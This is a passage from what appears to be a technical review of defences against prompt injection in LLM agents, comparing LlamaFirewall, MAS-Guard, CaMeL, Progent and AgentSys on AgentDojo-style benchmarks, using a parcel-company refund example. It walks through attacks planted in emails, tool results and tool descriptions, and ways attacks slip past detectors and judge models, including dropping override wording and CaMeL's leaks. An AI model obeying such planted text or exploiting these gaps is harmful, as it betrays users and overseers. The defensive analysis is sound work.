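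Meta's prompt favours letting the agent continue. It tells the judge to pass any action that is even indirectly related to the goal, any unrelated action that has no effect, such as waiting, and any action the judge is unsure about. These rules should reduce false alarms, but they also make some attacks hard to catch. If an employee asks the parcel assistant for a summary and it issues a refund, AlignmentCheck should flag the refund. If the employee asks it to send invoices and it sends one to a thief's address, AlignmentCheck would probably pass the action because it is related to the goal.

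AlignmentCheck's input leaves out tool results to keep planted text away from the judge, but this also removes legitimate explanations for the agent's actions. Suppose the courier's system returns a message telling the assistant to register a claim before refunding a lost parcel. The judge receives the registration but not the message that called for it. The agent's own reasoning may provide the missing explanation. Chennabasappa and colleagues observe that agents often write down their reasons for acting, and may state that they are transferring money because a website told them to.

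The judge sometimes doesn't need this reasoning. In one published run, a user asks an agent to look at two people's websites and send them feedback. The record contains only function names and web addresses. The judge approves a visit to one of the two sites, then flags a visit to a site the user never mentioned.

The agent's reasoning can also be wrong. In another of Meta's examples, an agent is ordering Halloween goods when a search result includes a planted sentence, written as if the user wanted to start over and see some saved apartments. The agent concludes that the user has changed the request. Meta gave this case to six Llama models, and all six flagged the agent's action. But the smallest, with about 1 billion parameters, objected to the product search, which the user had asked for.

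Small models generally did poorly as judges. On the AgentDojo benchmark, they blocked many attacks but also stopped so many harmless tasks that the agent became much less useful. Meta therefore recommends a large model and suggests using AlignmentCheck mainly for agents that handle sensitive data or take critical actions. To reduce the delay, Meta is considering running AlignmentCheck only on risky steps or training a smaller model to imitate the large one. Meta still describes AlignmentCheck as experimental.

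### MAS-Guard's separate judges

Kachuee and colleagues at Oracle use three judges with separate prompts. One checks the user's message for direct injection, another checks tool results for planted instructions, and the third checks whether the user's intent and the context support any tool call that could change something. All three run on Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, regardless of which model the agent uses.

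Calls that only read data skip the last judge, which saves time. The developer has to be careful about which calls count as reading, because fetching a web page can also send private data out. If the parcel company marked its web tool as read-only, this judge would never examine a request that did this.

MAS-Guard also has more possible responses than most safeguards. It can allow an action, give the agent feedback so that it can reconsider and correct itself, ask the user to confirm, or block the action. If several judges respond to the same event, the strictest response applies. The parcel company might let the assistant look up a parcel freely, ask an employee to confirm an unusual refund, and block an email containing other customers' addresses.

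### CodeShield

CodeShield, another part of LlamaFirewall, checks code written by an agent. It uses static analysis, inspecting the code without running it, and covers more than 50 known types of security weakness. In Meta's example, a coding agent copies a database query from a popular web post. The post contains no planted instruction for PromptGuard to detect, but the query is open to SQL injection. CodeShield rejects the code until the agent uses a safer method, such as a parameterised query.

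The scan has two stages. The first takes about 60 milliseconds. If it finds a possible problem, a more thorough second stage runs, which takes about 300 milliseconds. In Meta's own products, about 90 percent of cases need only the first stage.

Meta's researchers tested CodeShield on model-written code that they had labelled by hand, with 50 pieces in each of several programming languages. CodeShield flagged 79 percent of the insecure pieces (its recall), and 96 percent of its alarms were correct (its precision). A larger share of its alarms would be false for an agent that rarely writes insecure code, just as a detector's precision falls when attacks are rare.

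CodeShield also doesn't check whether the code should have been written at all. If the parcel assistant could write its own database queries, a securely written query for every customer's home address would pass.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

To test these components, researchers need agents that can do both useful work and damage. AgentDojo provides simulated offices, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack workspaces in which an agent can call tools. *AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of cases at over 900.

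Each security case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, while the attacker wants the agent to send calendar entries to an outside server. The benchmark inserts the attacker's text where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email or a shared file. After the run, ordinary code checks whether the agent took actions such as sending an email or moving money, so the score doesn't depend on a judge model.

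The benchmark can produce three measures. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the same share when the data contains planted text. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. A low attack success rate means little by itself, because an agent that refuses to do anything would score zero.

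### LlamaFirewall on recorded runs

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck on public records of ten models working through AgentDojo's 97 tasks, instead of running agents themselves. Each model had worked through the tasks once without an attack and once with planted text from a single attack template, "important instructions". PromptGuard scanned the user's messages and the tool results in each record, and AlignmentCheck, using Llama 4 Maverick, examined the agent's output.

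If either component flagged a successful attack at any point, the researchers counted the attack as prevented. If either one flagged a harmless run in which the agent had completed its task, they counted the task as failed. Each published rate corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 970 (ten models times 97 tasks), so the table also gives the implied counts.

| Safeguard | Successful attacks | Attack success rate | Completed harmless tasks | Utility |
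|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | 17.6% | 463 | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2, larger version | 73 | 7.5% | 456 | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 28 | 2.9% | 418 | 43.1% |
| Both | 17 | 1.75% | 414 | 42.7% |

PromptGuard prevented more than half of the successful attacks with almost no effect on harmless tasks. AlignmentCheck prevented many more but also flagged 45 of the 463 harmless runs that would have succeeded, or almost 10 percent. If the parcel company's assistant had similar error rates and one task in 1,000 contained an attack, AlignmentCheck would interrupt nearly 100 harmless tasks for every attack the assistant encountered.

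#### How far the misses overlap

Using both components was better than using either alone, but less so than it would have been if their misses were independent. PromptGuard missed 73 of the 171 successful attacks, or 42.7 percent, and AlignmentCheck missed 28, or 16.4 percent. With independent misses, the expected attack success rate for the combination would be:

17.6% × 0.427 × 0.164 = 1.2%

If PromptGuard and AlignmentCheck missed attacks independently of each other, about 12 attacks would have succeeded in the 970 runs, but 17 did. AlignmentCheck missed 11 of the 98 attacks that PromptGuard caught (11 percent) and 17 of the 73 that PromptGuard missed (23 percent). An attack that got past PromptGuard was therefore about twice as likely to get past AlignmentCheck as one that PromptGuard caught.

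The difference between 12 and 17 is only five attacks. If the misses were independent, an overlap of 17 or more would still occur about 3 percent of the time, and that figure is rough because the ten models worked on the same tasks. The data suggests that the misses overlap, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much. Another kind of attack could produce a different overlap.

#### What the recorded runs can't show

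Meta's scoring counts an attack as prevented even if AlignmentCheck flags it after the harm is done. For example, if an agent transfers money in its third step and AlignmentCheck flags something odd in its fifth, the attack counts as prevented even though the company has lost the money. Attack success rates in a live application could therefore be higher than those in the table.

Utility could be higher or lower in a live test. Meta counted a flagged harmless run as a failure, but an agent blocked from reading one web page might complete its task with another. Meta reports only whether the attack succeeded in the attacked runs, so the table doesn't show whether the agent still helped the user. Other researchers run the safeguard while the agent works. For instance, *StepGuard* (2026) places a guard model before each tool call on AgentDojo and measures both attack success and task utility.

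Meta's result also depends on one attack template. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that this is a narrow class of attacks and that PromptGuard alone may not be enough against others. The planted text was fixed in advance, so the result doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the defenses. Meta made both components and designed the test, and outsiders have more reason to look for cases where the components fail.

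The ten models in the records, which include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are also old. Together they completed less than half of the harmless tasks even without safeguards. A more capable agent may take actions that are harder to judge, and a false alarm is worse for the user when the agent would have completed the task than when it would have failed.

#### Meta's own attack collection

Meta also tested AlignmentCheck on more varied attacks. It built a simulated smartphone with apps such as a calendar, messages and email, and wrote 600 scenarios for agents that use them. Half were harmless, and the other half contained attacks spanning seven techniques and eight kinds of threat.

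With a sufficiently large judge, AlignmentCheck caught over 80 percent of the attacks and flagged fewer than 4 percent of the harmless scenarios. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, it caught over 83 percent of the attacks, with 2.5 percent false positives. On AgentDojo, it caught 84 percent of the successful attacks but flagged almost 10 percent of the successful harmless runs. A developer who relied on the in-house false positive rate could underestimate how often AlignmentCheck would stop a different agent.

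### PromptGuard 2 in live runs

Dhouib and colleagues ran PromptGuard 2 on AgentDojo and AgentDyn while the agents were working. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn on a similar design to AgentDojo, but with longer tasks. An average AgentDyn task takes about seven steps and involves three applications, compared with three or four steps and one or two applications on AgentDojo.

The agents were Gemma 4 12B from Google and Nemotron 3 Nano from NVIDIA. Each cell gives the result without PromptGuard, then the result with it.

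| Agent and benchmark | Attack success rate | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, AgentDojo | 39.5% → 16.1% | 84.5% → 84.5% | 64.0% → 42.9% |
| Nemotron, AgentDojo | 11.7% → 5.7% | 48.5% → 49.5% | 39.9% → 35.2% |
| Gemma, AgentDyn | 53.4% → 37.9% | 61.7% → 60.0% | 55.5% → 34.1% |
| Nemotron, AgentDyn | 17.6% → 12.8% | 25.0% → 25.0% | 19.6% → 15.7% |

On AgentDojo, PromptGuard reduced successful attacks by 59 percent for Gemma and 51 percent for Nemotron. Meta's recorded runs showed a 57 percent reduction, so this part of its result holds up well in an outside test. As Meta had also found, PromptGuard did almost no harm to tasks without attacks.

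The last column shows a drawback that Meta's test didn't measure. For every 100 attacked tasks that Gemma worked on in AgentDojo, PromptGuard prevented about 23 successful attacks, but the agent also completed 21 fewer of the users' tasks. This is probably because replacing a flagged tool result with a notice removes the user's data along with the planted instruction. The parcel company would still prefer an unanswered question to a stolen refund, but it can't count on a tool-result check to remove an attack and leave the rest of the task intact.

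PromptGuard was less effective on AgentDyn, where it prevented only 27 to 29 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Li and colleagues also found, in their own test with GPT-4o, that PromptGuard 2 gave too little protection. The ProtectAI and PIGuard filters removed too much on AgentDyn, including instructions that the tasks needed.

AgentDojo rarely reveals this second kind of failure. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. The agent can plan the others in advance. For example, when a user asks it to pay a bill in a named file, it must read the file and then send the money. A safeguard that treats any action outside that plan as suspicious will do well on such a task, but badly when a web page adds a necessary step. AlignmentCheck could have the same problem because it doesn't receive the page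 that explains the extra step. Meta's test contained few tasks that would reveal this.

Dhouib and colleagues also used InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark with 1,054 cases. Its basic version contains plain planted instructions, and its enhanced version adds wording that urges the model to ignore its earlier instructions. For Nemotron, PromptGuard reduced the attack success rate from 33.7 to 0.2 percent in the enhanced version, but only from 26.7 to 24.7 percent in the basic one. This is to be expected of a classifier trained to find explicit overrides. An attacker who leaves out the override has somewhat less influence on the model but evades the detector almost entirely.

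These researchers were promoting a competing approach, which retrains the agent's model to behave as if the planted text weren't there. Retraining Gemma this way lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 1.0 percent and raised utility under attack to 80.5 percent. The attacks were again fixed in advance, and a company that rents its model can't retrain it this way. How much a detector adds also depends on the model. Attacks on the newer Qwen3.8-27B succeeded only 5.8 percent of the time on AgentDojo and 4.2 percent on AgentDyn, even without any defence.

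### LlamaFirewall beside MAS-Guard

Kachuee and colleagues compared MAS-Guard with competitors including LlamaFirewall on six other benchmarks, four of which involve several agents working together. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent, the overall attack success rate was 27.1 percent without safeguards, 22.1 percent with LlamaFirewall and 4.8 percent with MAS-Guard.

This comparison makes LlamaFirewall look worse than it is at stopping harmful actions. More than a third of the attacks came from the OverThink benchmark, in which an attack succeeds if it at least doubles the number of reasoning tokens the model uses. That wastes money and time, but LlamaFirewall wasn't built to prevent it. Without OverThink, the attack success rates work out to 23.0 percent with no safeguards, 14.9 percent with LlamaFirewall and 7.5 percent with MAS-Guard.

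LlamaFirewall did best on Agent Security Bench, which tests whether an attacker can get a single agent to run a malicious tool. It cut the attack success rate by 56 percent, from 44.6 to 19.6 percent, whereas the combination reduced it by about 90 percent in Meta's own test. The benchmark's attacks were more varied than those in Meta's test, and included text that users typed and instructions planted in the agent's memory. LlamaFirewall made little difference on the four benchmarks with several agents.

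MAS-Guard had some advantages in this test. An automated process used its judges' failures on development data to improve their prompts. Kachuee and colleagues also had a coding model write the rules for each benchmark from the benchmark's documentation and a set of sample cases, none of which were in the final test. A parcel company could prepare its safeguards in a similar way, but it wouldn't have a description of future attacks. The prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly. The researchers also measured utility only on tasks without attacks.

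The three judges account for most of the improvement. Alone, they reduced the overall attack success rate from 27.1 to 7.8 percent. Adding a judge that compares messages with each agent's assigned role reduced it further, to 5.1 percent. Fixed rules about which agents could communicate, in what formats and with what capabilities, reduced the rate only to 26.4 percent when used alone.

### Judging ordinary tool calls

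A judge of tool calls has to check whether the function and values the agent chose fit the user's request. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested whether two ready-made judges, FlowJudge and GLIDER, could do this when no attacker was involved. The test used 13,054 examples from the HammerBench dataset, each containing a conversation, a list of the available tools, the agent's call and a label marking the call as correct or incorrect.

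The judges had to decide whether the function was on the list and relevant to the request, and whether the call included enough information to run. GLIDER reached an F1 of 0.38 and FlowJudge 0.09. FlowJudge's F1 rose to 0.50 with three worked examples in its prompt. When Mozilla.ai gave GLIDER worked examples, GLIDER judged the examples instead of the agent's call.

FlowJudge's explanations were also inconsistent. When an agent correctly looked up a speeding record, FlowJudge gave the call one point out of two in two runs and full marks in a third. In one of the low-scoring runs, its explanation marked all three requirements as met, then deducted a point for a missing date it had just listed as present. In the run with full marks, it treated the absence of the tool list from the agent's output as a flaw, although the list wasn't supposed to be there.

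A check for faulty calls can miss an attack. If the parcel assistant sends an invoice to a thief, the call can still be complete, relevant and correctly formed. Both judges are also based on a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, and Meta likewise found that small models made poor judges for AlignmentCheck. The test is therefore a reason to try out a small general-purpose judge before using it, but it is weaker evidence about large ones.

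### Why tool definitions matter

The model reads each tool's definition, including its description, before calling any tool, so an attacker who controls a tool can put instructions in the definition instead of the result. A check that scans only tool results will miss those instructions.

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attack's location matters. They gave 13 models the AgentDojo tasks along with a tool controlled by the attacker, and put the same attack text in either the tool's result or its description. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8 percent of the time through results and 74.6 percent through descriptions. The pattern was reversed for GPT-4.1, at 54.9 percent through results and 6.8 percent through descriptions.

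The researchers compared every pair of models. In 35 of 78 pairs, the model that resisted better in one condition resisted worse in the other. For most models, however, a test that used only tool results missed little. The higher of a model's two rates exceeded its rate for tool results by an average of 9.1 percentage points, but the median difference was 1.4. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 accounted for much of the average.

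How well a defence worked also depended on where the attack was placed. Repeating the user's request, or marking tool results as untrusted, greatly reduced successful attacks through results, but many more still succeeded through tool descriptions. A filter that took the descriptions into account reduced both. A stranger who can only send email can't change a tool's description, so attacks through descriptions matter to the parcel company mainly when it connects another company's tool, such as the courier's tracking service. The parcel company could scan the descriptions when it connects the service and again whenever the courier changes them.

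AlignmentCheck's listed inputs don't include tool descriptions, although it might still flag the harmful call that a poisoned description leads to. MAS-Guard can intervene when an application adds a tool, but none of the three judges in its test examples checks the new tool's description.

A judge can also need the definitions to interpret calls to legitimate tools. Suppose the parcel assistant proposes a refund with the amount 500. If the definition specifies cents, this is a $5 refund. If it specifies dollars, this is a $500 refund, which is probably a mistake or an attack. A function called "close case" might also email the full case file to an address in the call. Without the definition, the judge has to guess the effect from the name. Fomin's objection that PromptGuard 2 can't represent an agent's tools therefore also applies when no attack is hidden in the definitions.

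Developers can also use tool definitions for defence. Munirathinam's toolkit includes honeypot tools, an idea from network security, where defenders set up fake systems to attract intruders. The parcel company could define a function that appears to export all customer records but does nothing. No legitimate task would require it, so a call to it would be a strong sign that something has gone wrong. So far Munirathinam has tested only that the code works, and hasn't measured how many attacks the honeypots catch. The fake export function would do nothing against a thief who wants a refund, because the assistant already has a real tool for issuing refunds.

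## Limits on what a tool call may do

A detector estimates whether a text or an action is part of an attack. An authorization rule operates outside the model and determines whether an action may run, whatever text led to it. For example, a persuasive email can change the refund that the parcel assistant requests, but the refund system still applies its own limit.

A developer may also set an authorization limit too high or forget to cover a tool. These errors occur the same way every time, so a colleague can find them by reading or testing the code, whereas nobody can list in advance the attacks that a detector with 95 percent recall will miss.

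A limit written into the model's instructions is not an authorization rule. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and three AWS specialists. In their example, a system prompt tells an agent to show users only the records they have permission to see, and a user talks it into showing more. They recommend applying the user's permissions when the application fetches the records, so that the model never receives records the user isn't allowed to see. If the parcel company's lookup function always adds the logged-in customer's number to its database query, no wording can make it return her neighbour's address.

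### Rules for the refund tool

Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the access its task requires. When the parcel company's assistant is summarising complaints, it needs to read mail but not issue refunds, so the company can leave the refund function out of those sessions.

In sessions that do handle refunds, suppose the function takes a parcel number, an amount and, for customers whose card has expired, an account to pay into. Before it runs, ordinary code in the refund system compares the call with the company's own records:

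| Part of the call | Rule |
|---|---|
| Parcel | It must belong to the customer whose case the employee opened. |
| Reason | The depot's record must show the parcel as late, lost or damaged, with no earlier refund. |
| Destination | The money must go back to the card that paid for the parcel. |
| Amount | A refund up to the shipping fee runs. A larger one waits for an employee, or for a manager above $200. Nothing above the declared value runs. |
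| Daily total | Once unapproved refunds reach $400 in a day, all others wait for an employee. |
| Anything else | The system refuses the call. |

The last row is refusal by default, or default-deny. According to Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson call it the most critical pattern for securing agents when applied to tool calls, and suggest running the rules in a policy engine such as Cedar or Open Policy Agent. If developers forget to allow a legitimate call, such as a refund, they hear about the failure, whereas if they list only the forbidden calls, they may not discover a missing one until after a theft.

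The daily total limits how much an attacker can take without anyone's approval. With a possible loss of $20,000, the company's detector needed 99.995 percent recall to keep the expected loss as low as it was at the second stage. A limit of $400 reduces the required recall to 99.75 percent.

Rules like these take almost no time to apply. In *AgentWall*, Aravind (2026) measured an average of 0.2 milliseconds per decision in a prototype that checks agents' actions on a developer's own computer.

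The other tools need rules too. The email function could write only to the address in the customer's record, and the web function could contact only the courier's tracking service. However, after a planted file led Claude Cowork to send a user's files to an attacker's account on an approved service, Anthropic concluded that approving a domain amounts to approving every function available there. If the courier's website had a public comment page, the assistant could post customers' addresses on it.

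Isolation limits what an agent can reach. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user selected. The user's passwords stay outside the machine, so the agent can't disclose them. The parcel company can keep the bank login inside the refund system, so the assistant can request a payment but can't contact the bank.

### A planted email that no detector flags

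Suppose a thief buys a leaked list of a web shop's orders and sees on the delivery company's tracking page that one of the parcels is lost. He emails the company in the customer's name, says she has closed the card she paid with, and asks for the declared value of $180 to go to a new account. The email contains no text meant to override the model's instructions and doesn't mention AI.

1. PromptGuard 2 scans the email and passes it, because it contains none of the phrases the classifier looks for.
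2. An employee opens the customer's case and asks the assistant to settle it. The assistant reads the email and confirms in the depot's records that the parcel is lost.
3. The assistant proposes a refund of $180 to the new account. A judge model compares this call with the employee's request and passes it, because settling the case plausibly includes a refund.
4. The refund system looks up the original payment. The account in the call isn't the card that paid, so the system refuses and tells the assistant that refunds can go only to that card.
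5. The assistant tries again without the new account. This call satisfies the destination rule but exceeds the shipping fee, so it waits for an employee. If the employee approves it, the money goes to the real customer's card.

The thief's email fooled the detector, the judge and the assistant, but he got nothing because the rule on the tool call does not depend on the email's content. Sending a hundred reworded versions would not improve his chances.

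The rule depends on the payment record. If the assistant could also edit customers' payment details, the thief could ask for that change first, and the refund would then satisfy the rule. The company therefore has to keep the assistant from changing any record the rules depend on.

A real customer who has closed her card gets the same refusal. An employee can phone her on the number from her original order, but that takes time, and she may be annoyed.

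### Approving the exact action

When a refund needs an employee's approval, the employee should approve a specific call, including its parcel, amount and destination. The application then runs the stored call. If it instead prompted the assistant to continue, the assistant might generate a new call with a different amount, and the approval would apply to a call the employee never saw.

The application also has to produce the approval screen, because an assistant that has accepted the thief's story might describe the payment as a routine refund to the customer's new account. A screen built from the call and the company's records could show that the refund is for $180 and goes to the card used for the purchase, and that the depot recorded the loss on Monday. In Aravind's prototype, each rule can allow an action, deny it or require approval from the user, who sees the exact command before deciding.

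Claude Code's users had become less attentive as they received more approval requests, so Anthropic confined the agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it could change files only in the project folder and had no network access by default. Requests fell by 84 percent because the agent no longer had to ask about most actions. This made users less likely to approve by habit, although the figure doesn't show whether they read the remaining requests more carefully.

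Rittenhouse and Johnson would send every high-impact action to a person, however confident the system is, and let low-impact actions run unattended if confidence is high. The parcel company's rules similarly use the refund amount to decide when an employee must approve it. But the rules can't ensure that the employee checks the right facts. If the depot's record is wrong, the error will also appear on the approval screen, and even a careful employee will approve the refund.

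### CaMeL

Fixed rules work well for refunds because the company knows in advance where the money should go. But an office assistant with many tools has to send different files to different people depending on the task. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) derives the permitted sequence of actions from the user's request, then tracks the data that goes into each action.

CaMeL builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads that data but can't call tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains that CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A separate interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

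Suppose an employee asks the parcel assistant to send October's invoice to the packaging supplier, at the address given in the supplier's latest email. The privileged model might write:

```
email = latest_email(sender="supplier")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Where should invoices go?", email)
invoice = get_invoice("supplier", month="October")
send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

If the email also contains a request for a list of all customers, the request has no effect, because the program has no line that fetches such a list. Even if the attack on the quarantined model fully succeeds, the model can only return a value for `address`.

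A thief could still supply a false address, and the program would use it. CaMeL therefore attaches capabilities to every value, which are tags recording where the value came from and who may read it:

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `invoice` | Billing system | Staff and the supplier's registered address |
| `address` | Email from outside the company | Staff and the email's sender |

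Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a small Python function that checks these tags. A policy for `send_email` could require that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the message. The thief's address isn't among the permitted readers of the invoice, so the interpreter blocks the call. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) likewise notes that separating the two models protects the sequence of actions, but that protecting the data requires capabilities and policies. The same policy also blocks emails to a supplier that really has changed its address, until someone updates the register.

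#### Results on AgentDojo

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without its policies enabled. They combined 16 user tasks with nine attacks and planned three runs of each combination. Some attacked runs didn't finish, so the totals differ.

| Model | Policies | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
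| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

With the policies on, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only about half as many tasks. The test had only 16 tasks, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. Garby and colleagues also built a competing system, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses in CaMeL.

Most of the protection came from separating the plan from the data. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. The other 47 attacks could have worked within the plan, but even without policies they succeeded in only 3 of 282 runs. The policies therefore prevented few attacks in this test, and they had serious drawbacks. They would probably matter more against an attacker who knew about CaMeL and supplied false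 values instead of instructions.

In one case, the user asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, and the privileged model wrote a plan with a loop that could run whichever tool the file named. This undid the separation, so CaMeL behaved like an ordinary agent, and an attack succeeded with each of the two models until the policies were turned on.

Wen and colleagues, whose system AgentSys competes with CaMeL, found a similar loss on all of AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed 30 percent of harmless tasks, while an unprotected agent completed 64 percent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), however, describes the loss of utility as comparatively modest and likely to fall as models become better at planning and writing code.

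Better planning could help where a weak model writes faulty programs, and such faults may explain part of Wen and colleagues' result. It would help less with the loss in the banking tests, where both models completed 18 of 48 runs with the policies on, which suggests that the policies set the limit. Garby and colleagues also attribute the loss to restrictions that make many tasks impossible.

#### Leaks and tasks that CaMeL can't protect

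CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make the value count as trusted. They also found that a program could reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, because CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when a step that depends on a secret changes it. The code that retries failed programs runs outside the tracked part of the system and also leaked information. Each blocked attempt could reveal one yes-or-no fact, and repeated attempts could reveal an entire secret.

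An attacker would have to influence the program to exploit some of these leaks, which is difficult when the privileged model doesn't read the attacker's text. But the leaks show that a fixed rule is only as reliable as the information it checks. Garby and colleagues' own system has a computer-checked proof that tracked information can't leak in these ways. The developer still has to label each source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

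In some tasks, the tracking has no violation to detect. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill as a file instructs, and the attacker replaces the file, so paying the attacker is what the user asked for. The CaMeL paper places this case outside the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. The same case accounted for both successful attacks in 1,296 runs of Garby and colleagues' system, which lets a plan declare that it trusts an untrusted value. Without this option, the system blocked the attack, but the share of harmless tasks it completed with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75 to 62.5 percent.

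### Progent and AgentSys

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary agent loop and adds a rule check before each tool call. The rules allow or forbid a call based on the function's name and argument values. Forbidding rules take priority, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside text, and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

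In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list asks the agent to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes allowing the tools this requires as well. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model restricts Slack messages to that account. One of the emails then asks the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger.

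Progent handles these changes differently depending on whether they add permissions. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) the set that the proposed rules would allow, a change takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A program called an SMT solver checks this condition by searching for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones wouldn't. Restricting the Slack recipient passes the check. Adding the Slack tool or permission to forward mail fails it, so both changes need approval. In AgentDojo, only 6 percent of changes needed approval.

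Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with GPT-4o, and utility stayed about the same. But the simulated user in this test approved every new permission, so the result depended on the model proposing good rules. Attacks succeeded 2.5 percent of the time when the rules stayed as first written, and never when a person reviewed them. Progent enforces its rules deterministically, but in automatic use a fallible model still writes them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same problem and warns that text planted in tool results could lead the model to relax the rules.

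AgentSys relies mainly on isolation. Before calling a tool, the main agent lists the fields it expects back, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and returns only those fields. Wen and colleagues designed it this way because planted text does more damage the longer it stays in an agent's context. In tasks with four tool calls and no defense, attacks planted in the first result succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third.

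If a worker tries to call a tool that could change something, a judge model checks the call. The judge doesn't check the main agent's calls, and a field the worker returns can still contain an attacker's text. For example, an invoice address supplied by the attacker would fit the expected format, and the main agent could then use it.

Wen and colleagues compared all three systems using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo:

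| Defence | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% |
| Progent | 63.4% | 47.0% | 7.2% |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |

AgentSys has the best balance of security and utility in its own evaluation. Isolation alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.2 percent, though utility without attacks was 56.1 percent. The rest of the improvement came from the judge and a step that removes suspicious instructions and tries again. Progent did worse in this test than in its own evaluation, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini is worse at writing rules than GPT-4o.

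### What the rules cost and what they miss

People have to write the rules, and simple rules can make the wrong decision. Aravind tested 14 tool calls, and 13 got the intended decision. The exception was a request to delete a temporary folder, which should have gone to the user for approval. A rule against deleting the entire disk blocked it instead, because the rule matched any location that began with the same character. This error was harmless, but similarly loose matching in a rule that allows actions could let an attack through.

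Limits on tool calls need upkeep after launch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration. Developers who tire of this may grant broad access just to get the agent working. The upkeep is easier for the parcel company, which has only a handful of functions, than for a software company whose agent can run any command.

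Other tasks need more freedom than the rules allow. As *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* points out, a plan written in advance can't include necessary steps that appear only in untrusted data. This happens when the employee tells the parcel assistant to follow a partner depot's checklist. The company could let the assistant propose each step for approval, but the employee would then do much of the work.

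An attacker can also do harm with permitted actions. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a planted review that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. At the parcel company, a customer might falsely claim that a delivery was late, and if the depot had mistakenly recorded it as late, the refund would satisfy every rule. The limit on the refund amount makes this tolerable only if the company has set it at a loss it can afford.

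Limits on tool calls also do not prevent false answers, such as a summary that includes an approval no manager gave. The company can show the original email beside the summary, or require staff to check approvals in its records. A detector may also help.

Even a correct rule applies only to actions that pass through the point where it is enforced. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) confirmed this in *guardscope* by comparing the records of deployed controls with those of the operating system.

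### Which layer should carry the weight

Chennabasappa and colleagues present Meta's detectors as a "final layer of defense", needed partly because deterministic solutions are lacking. They wrote this in April 2025, when designs such as CaMeL were new. Their argument is still strong for a general-purpose agent whose developer can't list the permitted actions in advance. Meta doesn't rely on detectors alone, however. Chennabasappa and colleagues want their toolkit to support policies for particular applications, and Meta's later Rule of Two limits an agent's permissions directly.

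Rittenhouse and Johnson hold that "the model is never the control", as Help Net Security quotes them. On this view, a judge model can't be relied on to stop a planted email from triggering a payment, because the email may influence the judge as well. Their guidance does include some detection, such as content filters that remove personal data from an agent's output, but they don't let the most dangerous actions depend on it.

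Anthropic combines limits on the agent's environment with training, classifiers and checks on outside content. It expects the model's defences to matter more where the environment can't be restricted, but says they aren't enough on their own because they will always miss some attacks.

The three groups come closest to agreeing on the parcel company's refund tool. The rules are easy to state, the loss is measurable, and none of the groups would have much reason to prefer a classifier to a fixed destination for refunds. They disagree more about agents that browse the web or write software, where strict rules can make the agent nearly useless.

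They also tend to use different evidence. Judging by their paper, Chennabasappa and colleagues would accept a small loss of utility in exchange for a large fall in successful attacks. One of their comparisons allows each detector a 3 percent loss of utility and ranks the detectors by attack success rate. Such a test can show that a detector is worth adding, but the result is an average over the attacks the testers chose.

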